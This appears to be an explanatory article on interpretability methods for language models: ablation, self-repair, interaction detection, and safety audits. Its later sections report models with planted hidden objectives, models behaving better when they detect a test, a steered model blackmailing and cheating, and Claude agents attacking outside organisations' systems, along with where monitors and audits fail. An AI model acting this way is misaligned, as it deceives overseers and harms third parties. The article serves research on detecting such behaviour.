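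They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the score of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that score when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing information.

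Later layers compensated in two ways. After one attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more to the answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late feedforward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablating one of these layers would therefore make it look less than a third as influential as its direct effect suggests.

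### Self-repair of single heads

Removing a whole layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

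For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. Rushing and Nanda looked mainly at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed partial repair, but the amount varied so much between tokens that no simple rule described it. On some tokens, ablating a head with a helpful direct effect even improved the model's prediction.

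Part of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before calculating the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains without any component taking over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they describe the figure as a rough indication.

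The choice of ablation affects the rescaling. Setting the output of one head in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to zero shrank the divisor on every token examined, while replacing that output with the head's output from unrelated text shrank it on 91% of them. The suggested remedy is to avoid zero ablation or hold the divisor fixed.

Individual neurons account for more of the repair. The final feedforward layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the chosen head's direct effect. The neurons involved varied from token to token. In the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied. A list of repairing neurons from one set of prompts may therefore be of little use for another.

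Rushing and Nanda also suggest why true backups might exist, though they call the hypothesis speculative. Several heads may be able to do the same task, with the earliest one doing it and signalling that it is finished. If that head is missing, the signal never arrives and a later head does the task instead. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers started copying names when given the activations that the name movers usually receive. But they also noticed, without testing it systematically, that induction heads and previous token heads did not seem to have backups.

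### Backups and standing opposition

A later component that starts supporting the answer is different from one that had been opposing it and stops. The table compares the two in networks where a first part directly adds 1 to the output. The opposing case uses an example from Rushing and Nanda, in which a second part responds to the first by cancelling 70% of its contribution.

| Output or effect | Second part is a backup | Second part opposes the first |
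|---|---|---|
| Both parts working | 1 | 0.3 |
| First part removed | 0.7 | 0 |
| Second part removed | 1 | 1 |
| Both parts removed | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing the first part | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Interaction | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Removing the first part lowers the output by the same amount in both networks, and the interaction is also the same. Removing only the second part distinguishes them, because it leaves the output unchanged in the backup network but raises it in the other. The difference matters for safety because, if the output were a dangerous capability, removing the first part would eliminate it in the other network but leave most of it in the backup network.

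More recent work suggests that opposition is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added during ordinary runs with no ablation. The average similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent early in training and developed later.

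Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution to the next layer's input. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer added something similar to what was missing, especially in the earlier layers. They caution that removal puts the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use, and that the response to removal may have a separate cause. They did not find the opposition in GPT-2, so it probably does not explain the backup name movers.

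*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains the GPT-2 results differently, arguing that apparent self-repair reflects opposition already present in the intact model. On indirect object identification, all seven heads that fitted its account were counterweights, which oppose the answer and do so less when an ablation removes what they respond to. The heads that did not fit could still include true backups.

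Removing components can strengthen some of the remaining components and weaken others in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more to the answer. Heads that normally suppress copying did so less, and had almost stopped suppressing it by the tenth removal.

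### When an ablation changes nothing

A null result from one ablation does not show that a component is irrelevant. Suppose researchers ablate a feature thought to produce refusals, and the model refuses as often as before. The model may not use the feature, or another component may have taken over its role. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

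Measuring a component's direct effect can help reveal compensation. If the direct effect is large but removing the component has a small total effect, other components have probably compensated. But many components influence the output only through later ones, so they have little direct effect. For these, researchers have to hold the suspected backups fixed or remove them too.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find backups by removing heads jointly. It scores each candidate by how much more its ablation matters once the main heads are gone, which is the interaction with its sign reversed. The paper checks these scores by ablating the main heads while freezing one candidate so that it cannot respond, then measuring how much further performance falls. The scores correlated positively with this measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, though a correlation does not show how large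 the repair was. The cases covered four kinds of head, including the induction heads that Rushing and Nanda had thought were not repaired. The method also requires researchers to know the main heads already, so it cannot find a backup for a mechanism that nobody has located.

Self-repair is less of a problem for finding the main parts of a circuit than for deciding which borderline components to include. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important one tends to stand out even after later layers have hidden much of its effect. But a claim that nothing outside the circuit contributes depends on the decisions about borderline components.

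### One computation, many realisations

Compensation also supports a broader objection to explaining a model's behaviour through its components. Philosophers call a state multiply realisable if different physical arrangements can produce it, as when a human and an octopus both feel pain despite having very different brains. According to the objection, if different components can likewise produce the same behaviour, no particular component is its cause, and experiments on components are as unreliable a guide to behaviour as labels are.

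The premise is well supported. Besides the evidence of backups, researchers have found several equally accurate circuits for the same task within one model. This doesn't mean that causal methods fail. "Either of these heads is enough" is itself a causal claim that researchers can test by removing both heads, and the evidence for backups also came from interventions. The objection does show that one successful ablation is not enough to infer a unique cause.

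Joshi and colleagues use the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and that only a magnet can tell apart. Similarly, single ablations cannot distinguish an input to an OR unit from an input that the unit ignores, but a joint ablation can. What researchers can learn about a model therefore depends on which interventions they use.

When a layer has a backup, it is still unclear whether the cause is the layer that has the effect in the intact model or the circuit that compensates after the layer is removed. McGrath and colleagues raise this question and suggest approaching it with Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality. Roughly, in that theory something can be a cause even if a backup would have produced the same outcome, as long as the outcome depends on it when the backup stays inactive. On this view, the name movers cause the answer in an ordinary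 run, even though removing them barely changes it.

That answer is enough to explain a particular output, but predicting whether a behaviour will survive damage to the model also requires knowing the backups. The objection is strongest against claims of absence, because finding and disabling several routes to a behaviour does not show that no others exist.

### The cost of testing combinations

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so ablating each one alone takes 144 runs per prompt. Researchers could also test all 10,296 pairs of heads, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets.

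Testing even pairs of neurons is impractical. At 1,000 runs per second on a single prompt, testing each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons alone would take about five minutes, but testing all 47 billion pairs would take about a year and a half. Nanda's worry that harmless-looking neurons might do something harmful in combination is therefore difficult to address by exhaustive testing, even in a model from 2019.

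Researchers can avoid most of this work if they assume that few combinations matter. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) developed a method that uses this assumption to find interactions between parts of a prompt. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, but miss that the words are positive only as a pair.

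SPEX switches parts of the input on and off and writes the model's output as a sum over sets of parts:

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

Here m records which parts are on, k is a set of parts and F(k) is that set's weight. The sign is positive if an even number of the set's members are on, and negative otherwise. With two parts, the weight of the pair is a quarter of the interaction defined earlier. With more parts, the weight is a quarter of the pair's average interaction over every on–off setting of the other parts.

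This average can detect redundancy that a test on the intact network would miss. In the example where any one of three parts is enough, the interaction between two of them is 0 when the third is on and −1 when it is off, so the average is −0.5. However, about half the parts are off in a typical setting, so the weights describe a heavily damaged input or network as well as the intact one.

There are 2ⁿ weights for n parts. Kang and colleagues assume that nearly all are close to zero and that the large ones involve few parts. SPEX then works as follows:

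1. Run the model on a planned set of on–off patterns that sorts the weights into groups and reveals only the total for each group. If large weights are rare, many groups contain just one.
2. Shift the patterns and run the model again. This reverses the sign of some weights, depending on which parts belong to the set. The sequence of signs acts as a code that identifies the set, and an error-correcting algorithm reads it despite noise.
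3. Subtract the weights found so far. Groups that contained two large weights may now contain one, so the search can continue.

For 100 parts and sets of up to five, the method takes about 20,000 runs, compared with 79 million possible sets. Kang and colleagues report that it predicted the model's output up to 20% more accurately than methods that don't account for interactions.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also suggests that interactions within prompts are sparse, reporting that a prompt usually has only 50 to 150 important AND and OR interactions between its tokens. But sparse interactions between tokens do not guarantee sparse interactions between neurons or heads, and Kang and colleagues tested SPEX only on inputs. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that those tests covered only a handful of datasets. It also questions a comparison with human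 annotations, because the annotators marked which passages were relevant, not how the passages combined.

### Interactions between attention heads

Tens of thousands of runs still take a lot of compute for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. For example, if three parts interact strongly, some of the pairs among them should also have large weights. They checked this on 20 samples from two tasks. On average, over 80% of the sets formed by removing one member from one of the largest interactions were also among the largest.

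ProxySPEX runs the language model with random parts switched off and trains a set of decision trees to predict the results. Decision trees tend to pick up hierarchical patterns because they add one condition at a time. The method then reads the weights off the trees without running the model again.

Butler and colleagues applied this to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions about American history. They studied three groups of three layers, from the beginning, middle and end of the model, and measured accuracy after setting random heads in a group to zero. They then used the estimated weights to choose which heads to keep. The pruned models answered new questions more accurately than models pruned with a method that gives each head a separate effect. They also did better than the best of 5,000 random selections. This is evidence that the interactions are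 real, because accounting for them helped to predict which heads could be removed.

Interactions were also much stronger in the later layers, particularly between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot affect each other's outputs, so these interactions must arise afterwards. Later components may combine the heads' signals, or the interactions could come from normalisation or from using accuracy as the measure. Accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, so two heads that add separately to the correct answer's score can seem to interact when one of them is enough to put it ahead. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations. It also could not detect interactions between early and late layers, because it studied each group separately.

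Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their method does worse when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. Researchers can test how well the trees predict the model's output under new random ablations, but trees with a high average score could still be wrong about a rare combination of ablations. Suppose a model keeps some behaviour as long as any one of 20 heads works. If each test switches off every head with a probability of one half, all 20 are off in only about one test in a million. After 20,000 tests, the researchers would most likely have seen the behaviour every time and given all 20 heads a weight of zero.

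## Evidence from safety audits of large models

Auditors of a large commercial model cannot test every combination of its components, and they have no known algorithm to compare their findings with. They can instead look for representations that suggest a specific problem, such as a representation of the concept "this is a test", and change them to see whether the model behaves worse. Most published examples come from Anthropic.

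### A model with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. The objective was to appeal to the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, even when this made the model's answers worse for the user.

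The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all identified its objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out the behaviour. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not identify the objective. Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, confirms that interpretability tools helped some of the teams.

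The comparison suggests that deeper access helps, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from internal evidence and how much from the training data. Someone who finds training documents about the biases of reward models may not need to look at any features. The comparison also included only one model and only one team with limited access. If exactly one team had failed for reasons unrelated to access, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was that team.

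The internal evidence in this audit mainly supports the claim that the model represents the topic of reward models, because a feature responds to text about them. The teams could use that feature as a lead. It was easy to confirm the further claim that the model was pursuing the objective, because Marks and colleagues had planted the objective themselves.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) separates the question of whether a model has a misaligned objective from the question of what that objective is. A linear probe can address only the first, because it sorts activations into classes chosen in advance. The paper's technique trains a model to report its objectives, which addresses the second question without access to activations. An auditor who relies on it has to assume that a model trained to report some objectives will also report others.

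Planted objectives may also be easier to find than objectives that arise by themselves. Researchers usually plant them through fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training leaves detectable traces in a model's activations. An aim that developed gradually over the whole of training might leave fainter traces. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on several models with planted hidden behaviours, which makes the results less dependent on one model, but these behaviours may still be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

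### Suppressing signs of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Anthropic investigated this for the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report released with the model. Researchers identified representations related to being evaluated, suppressed them during test scenarios and measured how often the model misbehaved. Misbehaviour increased somewhat in some cases but remained less common than in other recent models.

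A large enough change to a model's activations can disrupt its behaviour whatever the change represents. The experiment therefore needs a control in which researchers suppress random directions by the same amount. If m_s is the rate of misbehaviour with the chosen representations suppressed and m_r is the rate with random directions suppressed, the effect of interest is

effect = m_s − m_r

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary runs and in 9% of runs with the chosen representations suppressed. If suppressing random directions instead raises the rate to 8%, general disruption explains nearly all of the increase. If it leaves the rate at 1%, the increase comes from something specific to the chosen representations.

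It may still be unclear what a direction represents. A direction that distinguishes tests from real conversations could represent that a story is fictional, or that nobody in it will come to harm. Suppressing it might change how the consequences of an action affect the model's behaviour, as well as whether the model detects the test. Random directions are a weak control for this problem because most of them probably represent nothing in particular. A stricter control would suppress an unrelated but meaningful concept to which the model is about equally sensitive.

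An increase in misbehaviour that survives such controls supports the claim that these representations help reduce it in the scenarios tested. It is also a reason to distrust the model's original test score. A null result is harder to interpret because backup routes or self-repair may hide the representations' effect.

### Adding emotion concepts

Researchers can also strengthen a representation instead of suppressing it, which they call steering. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published in April 2026, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they causally influence its outputs, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's interpretability papers. Strengthening the representation of desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat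 on a programming task it could not solve.

This is evidence of contribution, and it concerns misbehaviour directly. It shows that the representation can push the model towards these acts, but not how often it does so in ordinary runs. To find out, researchers would need to take runs in which the model blackmails someone without any steering, weaken the representation and see whether the blackmail stops. Although the direction tracks desperation in text and affects behaviour, this does not show that the model feels desperate.

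### Reading concepts that the model has not expressed

In these experiments, the auditor has to choose a concept in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) published in July, describes a way to list the concepts in an activation without choosing them first. The method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. It works in three steps:

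1. For an activation at layer ℓ, calculate how a very small change to it would alter the final layer's vectors at the same position and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian contains these rates of change.
2. Average the matrices over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The average, J_ℓ, keeps the activation's general tendency to produce certain words and removes effects peculiar to one prompt.
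3. Apply the average to the activation h and convert the result into a probability for every word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities serve as a description of the activation.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither number.

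Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variation.

The researchers then tested whether the J-space affects what the model reports. They asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

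Other directions that represent rugby might have worked equally well, so this result alone does not show that the J-space is special. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held about 6% to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They then repeated the swap with each part for 14 categories, rescaling the changes to the same size.

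| What they swapped | How often the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the representation inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

The remaining 5% could have come from later layers putting the concept back into the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space values at their normal levels, the effect fell to zero. This control is valuable because it blocks a route that ordinary patching leaves open.

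The method selects directions by their effect on output words, so some connection between the lens and the model's answers is built in. The difference between 59% and 5% is more informative because it compares two parts of the same representation. Together with the control, it supports a claim of contribution and part of a claim about mechanism, namely that verbal reports depend on the J-space. But the experiments concern sports and animals, so they do not establish that harmful plans must also pass through the J-space.

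### What the lens showed in safety tests

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens in alignment evaluations. It showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" in the model's internal states even when the output did not express them. It sometimes also showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as a test. Ablating those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. This extends the system card's approach to signs of testing that the model never mentions.

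Researchers examined two models that had been trained to misbehave. One catered to the biases of reward models, like the model in the blind audit, and the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

These words are evidence of presence only, since "trick" might refer to a trick in the prompt. Auditors can also notice the right words more easily when they already know what the model was trained to do. Ten words per token at each of 25 layers add up to 250,000 words for a 1,000-token transcript, and an auditor without that knowledge would have to decide which of them matter.

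Another experiment supports a stronger claim about behaviour. If the model reasons with concepts it is ready to express, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the J-space after training, and ablating the new representations reversed most of the improvement.

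The account of the J-space had predicted this improvement, and the ablation linked it to the predicted representations. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that the account can make correct predictions under new conditions and that these representations contributed to the improvement. But the prediction was about the effect of a training method, so the result provides little evidence about whether the lens would reveal an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

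### Why a model acted in one case

Incident investigators must explain a particular action, often one nobody expected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth case. In all four, the model's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

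In the fourth case, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried eight times to leave the exercise, without success. It then attacked a machine belonging to an outside organisation.

Anthropic looked for an explanation in the reasoning the model wrote during the run. The model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of the reasoning blocks, and these were clustered around one point. Anthropic also questioned the model afterwards. The model described the machine as a target built for the exercise in 79% of its answers, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise in the other 21%. It never answered that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated organisation.

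The model's written reasoning and its later answers both favour the explanation that it treated the attack as part of the exercise. But the model produced both texts, and neither directly records what caused the attack. Written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the action. The later answers come from new runs, so the model might have constructed an explanation instead of recalling one. Those answers were also split, so it is unclear whether the model had treated the machine as real.

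The 1% of reasoning that mentioned an unrelated party is especially hard to interpret. The model may have considered the possibility and judged it unlikely, or it may have given little weight to harming someone outside the exercise. Developers would need to respond differently in each case, because clearer information about the target might have prevented the attack in the first case but not the second.

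The natural test is whether the model would have stopped if it had represented the machine as someone else's. Researchers could rerun the model from just before the attack, with and without a change to that representation, and compare how often it attacks. The attack rates over many runs would be second-rung evidence. To answer the counterfactual question about the original run, researchers would also have to hold fixed the model's random word choices and the responses of the machines it was connected to. In both cases, they would have to know which activations represented the machine's owner.

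Explanations can also differ because people vary different conditions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents mainly reflected the misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

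These explanations are compatible. Without the internet connection, the models could not have reached anyone's real systems, and a more cautious model might have stopped even with it. But misconfiguration cannot explain every incident. In a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

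Anthropic has asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. This makes it easier for outsiders to challenge Anthropic's account, although a full set of transcripts would still not answer the counterfactual question.

### What a clean audit leaves open

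None of these methods can establish that a model has no hidden aim, because each searches a limited range of places and could miss something dangerous outside it.

| Method | What could remain after a clean result |
|---|---|
| Blind audit | An objective that the team had no suitable tool, or not enough time, to find |
| Suppressing signs of being tested | Recognition through other directions, or misbehaviour in scenarios that nobody tried |
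| Adding or removing emotion concepts | Misbehaviour that does not depend on those concepts |
| Jacobian lens | Concepts that the model uses without making them available as words |
| Scan of transcripts | Incidents that lack the signs the scan looks for, or transcripts that it leaves out |

Gurnee and colleagues provide evidence for the entry on the lens. They gave the model a passage set in the past and asked for the next word. The model continued in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. It appeared only after they asked when the events took place. So the model had used the tense in the first case without the lens showing it. A model could likewise use information about an opportunity to deceive someone without the lens showing "deceive".

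The basic lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions add noise to the average Jacobian. Their improved version calculates a separate Jacobian for each group of similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, so the original lens must have missed some of them.

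A search can miss evidence even when that evidence is ordinary text. Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set that also had internet access and contained the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

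The new scan found all four known incidents, which is a useful check, but four cases are too few to establish a low miss rate. A scan with an even chance of catching each incident would find all four about 6% of the time. The new scan is good evidence that such incidents were rare in the transcripts it covered. It is weaker evidence about harm that leaves no trace of internet access, and no evidence about what the models might do later.

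The value of a clean audit depends on its miss rate. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a hidden objective, and an audit finds three-quarters of these objectives and never raises a false alarm. It would find 15 and clear the other 85 models, including five with hidden objectives. A clean result would therefore reduce the chance that a model has a hidden objective from 20% to about 6%. Researchers can measure the miss rate for objectives they have planted, but they do not know it for objectives that arise on their own. A second method reduces the remaining risk only if it catches some of what the first one misses.

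### Hopes for an "MRI for AI"

In the 2025 essay mentioned above, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for a much more complete audit. He hoped that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding problems such as deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He expected this within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

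These hopes require different evidence. Detecting most problems requires a high success rate, which tests with planted problems can at least estimate. Amodei also suggested that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. Supporting that claim would take evidence that no jailbreak still works, which is much more than a high detection rate. He acknowledged that the available inventories of features were very incomplete. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

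A month later, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that the field should expect to fail. It compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules. Like Lillicrap and Kording, it argued that a large network is unlikely to compress into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. Such an explanation would probably leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

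The essay also cited a study of Chinchilla in which researchers took months to find components involved in a single task, and the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. It added that Google DeepMind had given sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. AI Frontiers recommended representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the circuits that produce them.

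The argument from compression matters less for most safety claims because they do not need a summary of the whole model. The point about unusual cases also applies to representation engineering, because a pattern found from typical examples of dishonesty may not appear in an unusual one.

### The pragmatic turn

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a less ambitious programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They suggested starting with a problem that matters for safety, choosing a task on which progress can be measured, and trying simple methods before complicated ones. They judge a method by whether it improves results on the task. A detailed account of a mechanism is worthwhile if it helps with this, but it is not the goal.

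Other researchers had become less hopeful about a single master technique. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* attributes this partly to disagreements between maps of the same model and partly to failures to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations and investigations of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

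One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If less of the computation behind an action appears in text, monitors of internal activity become more important, even if no one fully understands what they measure.

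The more ambitious aim still has supporters. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reports that some people at OpenAI greeted Cammarata's claims about readable neurons as a historic advance. But thezvi concludes that the work suggests some tasks will be easier than previously thought, not that interpretability is close to being solved.

### Whether a monitor needs a mechanism

The practical argument for not requiring a mechanistic explanation is that a monitor can be useful without one. If a probe detects 95% of the dangerous actions in a realistic test and raises few false alarms, a developer has good reason to use it now, because waiting for a full explanation would leave those actions undetected. AI Frontiers similarly proposes that developers set safety objectives and check directly whether a model's representations meet them.

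The probe's 95% score applies only to the conditions of the test. If researchers trained the probe on transcripts in which a model lies about unfinished work, it might have learned to detect either lying or unfinished work. The score would be the same in both cases until the model lied about something else. The probe for refusal described earlier has the same problem.

Further training can also change the relationship between a representation and behaviour. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, training put words such as "honest" into the J-space and also improved behaviour. Other training might add the words without improving behaviour, and a monitor that looked for them would be falsely reassuring. Developers would therefore have to retest the monitor after each round of training.

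A monitor with a known mechanism still needs such tests, since circuits can also fail on new prompts. Knowing the mechanism mainly helps by suggesting where the monitor might fail. Gao and colleagues used a circuit for counting brackets to predict which texts would mislead their model, and auditors could choose test cases for a monitor in the same way.

Developers can get some of this advantage without knowing the complete mechanism. In a contained test, they can suppress the representation that a monitor reads and check whether the misbehaviour stops. If it continues, the representation may be only a by-product, or the model may have another route to the behaviour. In both cases, the model could misbehave without the monitor detecting it. If the misbehaviour stops, and suppressing control directions does not have the same effect, the representation contributes to the behaviour in those scenarios.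 Developers would still have to repeat the test on new kinds of misbehaviour before relying on the monitor to catch them.
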